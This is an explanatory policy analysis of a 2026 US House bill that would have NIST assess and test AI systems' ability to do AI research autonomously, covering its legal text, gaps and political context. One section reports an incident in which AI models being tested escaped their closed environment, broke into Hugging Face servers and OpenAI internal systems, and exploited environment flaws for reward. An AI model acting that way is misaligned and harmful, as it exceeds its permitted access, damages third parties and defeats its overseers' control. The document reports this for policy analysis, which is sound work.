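# The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act: a US House bill on tracking AI that does AI research

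## What is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, and who would carry it out?

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) is a short bill in the US House of Representatives about AI systems that help build other AI systems. Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in August 2026 with Rep. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, as cosponsor. Its three main provisions all concern the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement agency. The bill would task NIST with assessing trends in what AI systems can do, including how well they can do AI research on their own. NIST could agree to test a leading company's model before release only if the company committed to disclosing, on request, how much it had used AI to build that model. The test would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research. In early September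 the bill was in committee.

The Congressional Record (2026), the official account of proceedings, lists the bill's introduction on August 27, with a referral to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Two legislative trackers, OurCongress, in *H.R. 10180* (2026), and PRIA, in *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, give the same date. Whitesides announced the bill on August 29, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and Harrigan followed on August 31. Both press releases say the bill was introduced "today", so accounts that rely on them can give a date that is a few days late. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

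The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) fills barely four pages of widely spaced type. The version on Harrigan's congressional website is stamped August 20 and has a blank where the bill number would go. Its long title matches the entry in the Congressional Record word for word.

A company would have obligations to NIST under the bill only if it chose to have a model tested. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan stresses in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that participation stays voluntary and the bill creates no new regulatory mandates. The heading "New rules for frontier AI developers" in PRIA's summary for the general public is a little misleading, because the restriction falls on the NIST Director, who could no longer sign a certain kind of agreement unless it included required terms. PRIA also expects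 safety researchers and auditors to get clearer material to review, but the bill has no provision for publishing what developers disclose.

### NIST and its AI testing centre

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and is known outside AI for things like atomic clocks and encryption standards. Its AI work is similar. According to NIST's *Super intelligence*, staff study how to measure the performance, reliability and security of AI systems, build tests, write voluntary guidelines and support voluntary international technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI and has no general power to make a company hand over a model, to fine it, or to hold up a release.

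Inside NIST, one small office tests the most advanced models. It has had three names in three years:

- From 2023 it was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to lead federal work on AI safety, including the evaluation of advanced models.
- In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.
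- In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The 2025 name change dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick presented it as a turn towards innovation. But FedScoop wrote at the time that the centre's primary role was more or less the same, since it would still evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI systems.

The 2026 name came from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. It replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as the Commerce Department explains in *Super Intelligence*. The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Business Today quotes in *'AI is like fake news'*, so the centre's subject matter is the same as before. AI researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean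 a hypothetical AI that outdoes people in practically every field. Whitesides used the word in that sense when he presented the bill as a way to reduce the risk of superintelligent AI.

The abbreviations CAISI and CAISSI are both still in use. NIST's news list for December 2026 includes a CAISSI request for comments on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift" and an item on CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI was the name when Whitesides introduced the bill, so it is the convenient one to use here.

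The centre's name changes easily partly because the centre has had no statute of its own. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to give it one, called it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a brand-new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A House Science Committee (2026) text from June, for a separate bill numbered H.R. 9363, would have the Commerce Department establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would be the centre's fourth name and have the same initials as its second.

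None of this would affect the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which gives its duties to the NIST Director and never mentions CAISI. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says in its announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that CAISI would do the monitoring. That is the natural reading, since CAISI already does this sort of testing, but the Director could give the job to someone else at NIST.

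The centre's present job description is on its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of foreign adversaries and looks for hidden backdoors in the latter. (On paper the centre answers to the Commerce Department, though PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), carried a report in November that officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.)

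AI's ability to do AI research is not among the risks on that page, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute as government bodies that were already evaluating related capabilities in early 2025. The bill would make this work a standing legal duty. At present, the centre's leadership can start or stop it as it chooses.

### Testing a model before release

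A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. The bill sets no technical threshold for "frontier" and lets the NIST Director decide what qualifies. Other bills set a numerical threshold. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much more restrictive proposal from September 2026, generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure that a new cabinet secretary would adjust every year, as The Standard reports in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. With a numerical threshold, companies can tell in advance whether the law covers them, but the threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing. The Director can take such changes into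 account, though the decisions would be somewhat harder to predict. That drawback seems small here, because a company that dislikes the Director's decision can decline to sign.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before the developer releases it. The developer gives evaluators access to the model, and they record how far it gets on tasks such as finding and exploiting a security hole in software. If the results are worrying, the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release.

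However, a company can use a new model in its own laboratories well before releasing it to customers. Whitesides's office points out that the most advanced systems at the largest labs are not always the public ones. This gap between internal use and release is significant for AI research automation, meaning the use of AI to do the work of building AI, because a model could help build its successor for some time before any federal evaluator had tested it.

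CAISI also tests models that are already public. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and CAISI assessed it afterwards. The centre doesn't need the developer's permission for a test like that, but it needs a testing agreement with the developer to test an unreleased model.

CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and adds that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section describing them from its website without giving a reason. The bill uses the term "memorandum of understanding", a document in which two parties set out what each intends to do. NIST also has one with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI that federal offices buy. The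 bill's conditions would not affect that memorandum, because they apply only to those with frontier developers for testing before release.

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) criticized a White House plan for early access to new models, arguing that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. The same objection applies to the voluntary basis of H.R. 10180, which would not require any action even if a model turned out to be very good at AI research. The bill is a way to gather information, and its value depends on what that information is about.

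### What "self-improving" means

When the sponsors describe self-improving AI, they usually mean a company using its current model to do part of the work of making the next one. This is less direct than a program rewriting itself, which the phrase suggests. The model's share of the work can be small or large, and it helps to separate three degrees.

At the lowest level, AI helps researchers, who still decide what to try and check the results. For example, an engineer asks a model to write code for a training run, then reads the code and uses it. This is now ordinary practice. Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

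At the next level, AI carries out whole research tasks. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing a certain kind of text from the training data makes a small model better at arithmetic. The AI system writes the code, trains one model with the text and one without it, compares the two and writes up the answer. The researcher may read only the conclusion and never look at the code or the experiment.

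At the highest degree of automation, an AI model would run the development of its successor. It would choose which designs to try, set copies of itself to run the experiments, assemble the training data, and train and test the new model. People might set the budget and approve the release. Anthropic's outline of this progression, which The Decoder reproduces, starts with human programming, passes through simple chatbots and ends with systems that could eventually train themselves. IFP, a Washington think tank, interprets a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies as claiming that full automation of AI research is close.

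The upper two degrees differ mainly in who decides what to do next. Anthropic tried to measure this by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing the next step Claude proposed with the one the human had chosen. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Much of research consists of such choices, so a model that makes them well needs much less direction.

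People use the related term "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. Strictly, it means a loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. More loosely, it means any use of new models to develop more advanced ones, as in the Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Recursive self-improvement in the loose sense is already happening.

The bill uses neither term in its operative text. It says NIST should assess and test the ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system, but it does not define "autonomously". "Conduct" clearly covers the two upper degrees, AI that does whole research tasks and AI that runs the development of its successor. "Facilitate" could extend the phrase to AI that merely helps, but "autonomously" narrows it. A model that answers an engineer's question about a bug facilitates research,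 but hardly on its own. An agent that watches a training run overnight and repairs it when it crashes arguably does facilitate research autonomously. Much of the lowest degree therefore falls outside the phrase, and NIST would have to decide about the rest. The disclosure provision omits "autonomously", so NIST could also ask a developer about everyday coding help.

The sponsors give two reasons for tracking all this. If AI does more of the work of building AI, progress could speed up a great deal, leaving governments and companies less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. People would also check less of the work as they do less of it themselves, so a flaw in one model could pass unnoticed into the next. The size of the speed-up is disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2026, found no consensus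 on whether progress would accelerate or level off. It warned that new data might not settle the question, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. It still called for better access to indicators of automation, because the existing ones were too limited to measure or forecast the trend.

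## What exactly would the bill change in the law?

The bill would amend only section 22A of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Act. Congress added that section in January 2021, and it appears in the U.S. Code as 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, "Standards for artificial intelligence". It gives NIST its AI mission, which includes developing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The bill would add paragraph (b)(6) on assessing trends and a new subsection (h) on testing agreements. The rest of the bill would provide a short title, change some punctuation and reletter the existing subsection (h).

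The quotes here come from the August 20 House draft. PRIA's summary of the bill as introduced describes the same provisions, so any differences between the draft and the introduced bill are probably small.

### The power to assess trends

Subsection (b) of section 22A lists five "supporting activities", including measurement research, datasets and contracts, that the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology "may" carry out. The bill would add a sixth, assessing trends in the capabilities of AI systems, including their ability to do AI research autonomously.

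The new item falls under the same "may" as the other five, so the bill permits the assessment but does not require it. Section 22A uses "shall" where Congress wanted to require something. Under subsection (c), for example, the Director "shall work to develop" the risk framework within two years, and subsections (e) and (f) set one-year deadlines for guidance on data sharing and on documenting datasets. When a law uses both words, courts generally read "may" as leaving a choice.

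The official title in the Congressional Record fits this reading, since it describes a bill "to authorize certain assessments", but the press releases don't. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the bill as "directing" CAISI to monitor trends, and the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan says it "directs" NIST to do so. MeriTalk repeated the word in its news report, and PRIA's summary calls the assessment a "new duty" of the Director. But a Director who never assessed anything under (b)(6) would not violate the bill. The House Science Committee could easily fix this by moving the assessment into its own subsection, starting with "The Director shall".

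The permission in (b)(6) would probably add little. Paragraph (b)(1) already lets the Director support measurement research on AI safety and on benchmarks, plus "all other areas" that the Director thinks critical to trustworthy AI. A broader clause outside section 22A, quoted in NIST's own sheet of its legal authorities, authorizes "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the purposes of the NIST Act. It would be hard to argue that NIST may not study AI research automation today. In practice, a Director could cite (b)(6) if someone in the administration asked why NIST was spending time on the subject, and members of Congress could cite it if NIST was not.

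The paragraph also covers more than the sponsors' summary suggests. It applies to capabilities that "might contribute to scientific research and development breakthroughs", with AI research as the named example, so a model that plans chemistry experiments would qualify too. The press release from Whitesides's office describes it as covering "specifically" how AI systems develop later AI models. The release's headline also includes "reduce the risk", but the words "risk", "safety" and "security" don't appear in the bill.

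The Director would base the assessment on whatever developers disclose under the new subsection (h), "if any", and on "other information". NIST could therefore do the assessment even if developers disclosed nothing, using public benchmarks, published research and its own tests of models that anyone can download.

### The conditions on testing agreements

Under present law NIST and a company can put more or less what they like in a testing agreement. Paragraph (b)(5) of section 22A lets the Director make contracts "on such terms as the Director considers appropriate". New subsection (h) would take away some of that freedom. The Director "may not enter into" a memorandum of understanding with a frontier developer for pre-deployment evaluation unless it meets two requirements:

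- The developer must agree to disclose, if the Director asks, how far AI was used in researching or developing the model under test.
- The evaluation must include the model's own ability, "if any", to do AI research autonomously.

This is the compulsory part of the bill. Any ongoing duty to test for AI research ability comes from subsection (h) and arises only when there is an agreement to sign.

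NIST can already ask for both terms in negotiations, but the bill would stop the Director from giving them up to get a deal. Suppose a company is willing to let NIST test its model for hacking ability but refuses to discuss how it built the model. NIST could accept that today, but under the bill it would have to turn down the whole memorandum, including the hacking tests.

The testing requirement is loose. Whitesides's office says the bill would "standardize" evaluations of autonomous research, but the text sets no standard. It does not specify how long or hard the test should be, or what a model would have to do to show the ability. The test covers research on or development of "an artificial intelligence system", which need not be a frontier one. A model that built a small spam filter without help would, strictly speaking, have autonomously developed an AI system. NIST would have to choose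 tasks hard enough for the result to be interesting, but a Director who cared little about the subject could choose easy ones and still comply.

The drafting is also slightly odd, because the requirements have to be "satisfied" before the Director signs, but the evaluation takes place afterwards. The sensible reading is that the memorandum must provide for the evaluation. It is unclear whether anyone would have broken the law if NIST signed such a memorandum and then ran out of time to do the evaluation.

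### What a developer could be asked

The disclosure requirement covers the AI that helped build the model under test, but not the developer's plans for that model. The helping system can be any "artificial intelligence system", so a rival's coding tool would count as well as the developer's own models.

The bill gives three examples of what the Director might ask for. One is a metric that the developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business", meaning one it already tracks for its own purposes, such as the share of new code that AI wrote. This keeps the burden low, because the company doesn't have to invent a metric for NIST. The figure is also somewhat more believable, because managers presumably relied on it before any official asked to see it. But a company that tracks no such metrics would have none to hand over, and two companies may track quite different ones.

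Another example is an estimate of how far the developer used AI "without human review". This is closer to the sponsors' concern, because a large share of AI-written code matters less if engineers read all of it. Companies may well not have this figure, so producing it could take some new work. The bill does not define "human review". An engineer might read every line, read a summary, or approve a batch of changes after automated tests have passed, and it is unclear which of these count.

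The last sample is a description of the method behind that estimate. NIST needs it to interpret the estimate. As worded, it applies only to the estimate of unreviewed use, and there is no matching request for the method behind the company's ordinary metric.

NIST could ask for that method anyway, because the words "such as" make the three items examples. The Director doesn't have to ask for any of them and may ask for something else related to the extent of AI use, like the share of experiments that an AI system designed. PRIA's summary is therefore inaccurate when it says that developers "would need to disclose" the three items. A developer might object that it has met its obligation once it provides "any of the following". The better reading is that the Director's request determines what the developer must provide, but a careful NIST lawyer would put that in the memorandum.

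The phrase "upon request" matters more, because the developer never has to disclose anything if the Director never asks. Harrigan's office says the bill ensures that agreements "include sharing relevant metrics and estimates", which makes the sharing sound automatic. Whitesides's office uses the more accurate phrase "authority to request". NIST officials can already request whatever they like, but under the bill the developer would have promised in advance to answer.

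The promise also seems to apply only during an evaluation. The developer must disclose "in carrying out such evaluation", so it could reasonably say that its obligation ended when the testing did. The text doesn't provide for regular updates between one model and the next.

### Would existing agreements be covered?

The prohibition is on entering into a memorandum, so it would apply to agreements that NIST signs after the bill becomes law. It would not affect agreements already in force.

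This could leave a large gap, because the existing agreements are not written for one model at a time. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the August 2024 announcement of its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, says each memorandum sets up a framework for access to "major new models" before and after their public release. Such a framework can cover successive models without a new signature, whereas the bill is worded for a memorandum to evaluate one particular frontier system. If the Director reads the bill that way, each new model might need its own memorandum, but if the Director treats an old framework as sufficient, the conditions might not apply to that developer for years.

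Renegotiating existing agreements would probably bring them under the bill's conditions. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three new agreements and said that earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A replacement agreement signed after the bill took effect would be a new memorandum under any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether a short amendment to an old agreement would count as one. Neither announcement gives an expiry date, so it is hard to say when the question would come up. The bill could settle it with one sentence applying the conditions to existing agreements after, say, six months.

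### Agreements on another legal footing

In its 2024 announcement, NIST called each deal a "Memorandum of Understanding", which is the bill's term. In its May 2026 announcement, it called the deals "agreements" throughout and named no legal authority for them. This could affect whether the bill covers the newer deals, because the bill does not define "memorandum of understanding". If they do the same job as the older ones, a change of label alone should not take them outside the bill, and a Director who relied on it would look evasive. The Director would have a better argument if the newer deals had a different legal basis.

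Subsection (h) applies when the Director is "carrying out subsection (b)" of section 22A. But NIST does not need subsection (b) to make agreements, because a separate provision, 15 U.S.C. 272(b)(4), gives it a general power to make contracts, cooperative research arrangements and "other transactions", in nearly the same words as paragraph (b)(5). A Director could sign a testing agreement under that general power and say that he or she was not carrying out subsection (b).

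That argument seems weak. "Carrying out subsection (b)" most naturally describes the kind of work, whichever power the Director cites on the signature page, and subsection (b) is about measuring AI systems. The bill would strengthen this reading by adding the assessment of AI capabilities to the list.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, would be a more serious way out. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with companies and other outside bodies. 15 U.S.C. 3710a defines a CRADA as an agreement in which the laboratory provides resources such as staff, services and equipment, the outside party provides similar resources or money, and both work towards "specified research or development efforts". The government may not pay the outside party.

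Model testing could fit that definition. The company would provide access to the model, NIST would provide evaluators and computers, and the research would be on how to measure the model's abilities. CAISI already uses this kind of agreement. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), it signed one in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing confidential data without exposing it. That project is about evaluation methods, and OpenMined is not a frontier developer, but an agreement with a frontier developer could take the same legal form.

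As worded, the bill's conditions probably would not apply to a CRADA. Subsection (h) restricts only memorandums of understanding, and Congress has treated CRADAs as a separate type of agreement for forty years. One could argue that the conditions do apply, because paragraph (b)(5) mentions "cooperative research and development arrangements" and a CRADA on AI testing would therefore carry out subsection (b). The CRADA law also has a clause saying that it does not limit agencies' other powers, but this is little help either way, since the issue is whether the new subsection restricts CRADAs.

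The bill also has two narrower gaps. It binds only the NIST Director, so a developer could make an agreement with another federal agency without including either term. It covers only pre-deployment evaluation, so an agreement to test a model after release would not need to include them either. The CRADA problem is the most worth fixing. The drafters could replace "a memorandum of understanding" with "any agreement", so that the conditions apply whatever the agreement's legal form.

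### What the bill leaves out

Several things that often appear in a law of this sort are missing. Existing law makes up for some of them.

- **Definitions.** Besides "autonomously", the bill leaves "human review" and "pre-deployment" undefined, and section 22A has no definitions of its own to fall back on. If "pre-deployment" means before public release, as in NIST's May 2026 announcement, a test would still count after months of internal use.
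- **Deadlines.** There is no date for a first assessment of trends and no time limit for a developer to answer a request.
- **Money.** Section 22A authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising by 10% a year to $93.7 million in 2025, where the list stops. The bill would turn this old subsection (h) into subsection (i) without adding a year. Congress can fund the work without a current authorization, but the bill itself brings no new staff or computing power.
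- **Penalties.** A developer that refused to answer would face no fine, and NIST would have no right to inspect its records to check an answer. General federal law against knowingly false statements to the government would still apply.
- **A report to Congress.** The bill does not require one. The next section of the NIST Act, 15 U.S.C. 278i, already says the Director must keep the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee "fully and currently informed" of all NIST's activities. The committees could use it to ask for the findings, though it does not require a written report or a public one.
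- **Confidentiality.** The bill has no rule on who may see what a developer discloses. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, so the figures might travel further than the company expects. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public.

A CRADA offers a company more confidentiality. Under the CRADA law, an agency may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from its partner. For up to five years, it can also protect comparable information produced by the joint research, which might include test results. A developer could therefore have a legitimate reason to prefer a CRADA even if it did not mind answering the bill's questions.

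### An invented case from start to finish

Suppose the bill has become law, and a company, Northlake, is about to release a model, N5. Northlake has no agreement with NIST but wants it to check whether N5 could help someone break into computer networks. The Director decides that N5 is a frontier system. Northlake's lawyers send a draft memorandum that covers only hacking, and NIST replies that the Director cannot legally sign it. Northlake could refuse the agreement and release N5 untested, but it accepts the two extra terms and signs.

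NIST's evaluators get access to N5 with some of its safeguards switched off, so they can see what it can do. Meanwhile, the Director asks for Northlake's figures. The company's internal dashboard shows that its engineers made 10,000 changes to N5's training code and that AI wrote 6,000 of them. Northlake reports the share written by AI, an ordinary business metric, as 60%.

The estimate of unreviewed work takes longer to work out. Engineers approved 4,500 of the AI-written changes, and the other 1,500 went in after only automated checks. Northlake could report 15%, as a share of all the changes, or 25%, as a share of the AI-written ones. But for 1,000 of the approved changes, the engineer had read only a summary, which an AI system had also written. If those count as unreviewed, the total rises to 2,500, and the percentages become 25% and about 42%. All four percentages come from the same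 records. Northlake reports 15%. The Director asks for the method, learns about the summaries, and can then calculate the other three percentages.

The Director also asks what share of the experiments behind N5 an AI system proposed. Northlake has never tracked this. The bill covers the request but doesn't specify whether a company must produce information it doesn't have, so that depends on the memorandum. Northlake replies that it doesn't know, and NIST doesn't pursue the question.

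Now the evaluators test N5 itself. They give it a small language model and a fixed amount of computing time, and tell it to make the model better at arithmetic. Working without help, N5 tries several changes to the training data, throws out the ones that fail and ends up with a clear improvement. NIST records the result and tells Northlake.

The bill does not require anyone to do anything further. Northlake can release N5 the next morning. The Director may add the figures and the test result to an assessment of trends or leave them in a file. If a member of the House Science Committee asks about the work, NIST has to keep the committee informed but does not have to publish anything. Six months later Northlake finishes N6, having used N5 for much of the work. If the memorandum covers only N5, NIST needs a new one, which must include the two terms, before it can test N6 under the same kind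 of arrangement. If it covers later models as well, the Director can ask the same questions about N6 straight away.

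## Why was the bill introduced in August 2026, and what are its chances?

Rep. George Whitesides's office linked the bill to two events in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and a week after OpenAI disclosed this, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. Both events made it easier to get attention for such a bill. But Whitesides had already proposed much the same idea to the House Science Committee in June, and the committee had accepted it. The bill doesn't seem to have moved since August and will very probably lapse in January 2027. It seems to have a better chance in the next Congress.

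### The July incident

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more capable model that it used only for research. OpenAI had loosened some safeguards for the test, but the models should have stayed in a closed environment without direct internet access. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

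Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and OpenAI realized only days later that its own test was the cause, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI then deactivated the research model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had also forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

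On August 26, the day before Whitesides introduced the bill, OpenAI published a technical report that made the episode look worse. The company had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. During the break-in, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

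By then, Anthropic and Meta had also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, and the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies released a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

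Many of the signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. A copy of the list from the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

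Anthropic's staff signed the open letter at a much higher rate than staff at other companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a rough count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn figures for company size. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

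Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagree about whether anyone should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down for people to survive. The wording is loose enough for both camps to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticized it for playing down the danger.

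### Does the bill fit these events?

The incident was a failure to contain models during a security test, so it is a poor match for a bill about AI that does AI research. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides complains that no federal agency had "advance visibility" into the incident, but the bill would not have provided any.

If the bill had been law in the spring of 2026, there would have been no reason to schedule a pre-deployment evaluation of the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it. NIST might have evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, in which case it would have tested whether the model could do AI research and could have asked how much AI had helped build it. Neither answer would have revealed that agents were getting out of their test environment. OpenAI's own staff had seen signs of this but hadn't grasped how serious they were. A requirement to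 report such signs to the government might have helped, but the bill doesn't include one.

Training provides a looser connection. OpenAI found evidence that it had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident by sometimes rewarding models after they exploited flaws in their environment. Mistakes like that could become harder to catch if AI systems ran more of the training and people checked less of it. That worry is reasonable, but the incident is weak evidence for it, because nothing reported so far suggests that an AI system had set up the training.

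The bill fits the employees' statement better. Any deal to slow the automation of AI research would need a way to measure how automated each company's research is, and NIST could start learning how to do that. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wanted to begin with "stronger domestic transparency" about things like training, internal use of models and the pace of progress, but warned that transparency would not solve an international race.

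The bill would do little of what the statement's signers asked for, although Whitesides's office says it "responds directly" to the statement. The signers wanted an international effort and tools to control the pace. The bill has no international component and would not give anyone a way to slow that pace. At most, it would supply some of the information needed to design those tools, and only from companies that agree to testing.

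### The sponsors' own arguments

Whitesides's main argument for the bill is that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast". He adds that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly people are handing this work to machines. He wants federal evaluators to know "who is actually training and improving these models".

Whitesides's phrase "flying blind" is a bit strong, since Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code was public in June. But Anthropic chose to publish that figure and can stop whenever it likes, and officials can't make other companies produce a comparable one. The complaint is better supported if it means that the government depends on what companies decide to announce.

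Harrigan bases his case for the bill on the pace of AI progress and on American leadership. He says that progress "could accelerate dramatically" as AI takes on more of the work of building AI, and that the government needs a clear picture of what the most advanced systems can do. His office promises to get that picture without "new mandates on American companies". Its announcement doesn't mention the Hugging Face incident or Pacing the Frontier, and it doesn't use the word "risk".

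These arguments can support the same bill because it does so little. People who fear self-improving AI and people who mainly want the United States to stay ahead both want to know how close it is. Their agreement might end if NIST found that a model could do most of a laboratory's research unaided, because Whitesides might then want restrictions that Harrigan has promised to avoid.

### Earlier interest in Congress

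The idea of federal tests for AI self-improvement predates the summer's events. In early June, almost three months before H.R. 10180 was introduced, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called for roughly what the bill would do. He argued in a letter to the Trump administration that agencies should use any voluntary testing of the most advanced models to consider the risk that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Banks supported a new presidential order on AI and cybersecurity and wanted similar attention to other dangers.

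Banks followed up on August 5 with a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) also cites the Hugging Face incident, which is a more natural example in the letter because its main cause was an unreleased model.

Also in June, when the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, Whitesides offered an amendment to have the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. The committee adopted it by voice vote, meaning that nobody insisted on a count. H.R. 10180 covers the same subject in its paragraph on trends. The committee's short summary of the amendment doesn't mention conditions on testing agreements, so those seem to be the main thing that H.R. 10180 adds.

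The July events therefore explain the bill's timing and how it was promoted better than they explain its contents. Other members of Congress drew stronger conclusions from the same events. House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the Pacing the Frontier petition on August 4 and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

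### The bill's progress

H.R. 10180 has been with the House Science Committee since August. In early September, PRIA still listed Harrigan as the only cosponsor and showed no recorded votes. The committee does not seem to have held a hearing on the bill or a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

The committee may still be open to the idea. In June it approved ten AI bills, eight unanimously and two with a single vote against.

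| Bill | What it would mainly do | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Give more researchers access to computing power and data | 29–0 |
| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act | Expand AI scholarships and training | 33–0 |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Support AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | Have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models | 35–0 |
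| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Have NIST support ways to identify AI-generated content | 35–0 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Set up voluntary reporting of AI failures to NIST | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Train people to build and evaluate trustworthy AI | 35–0 |
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data | 29–0 |
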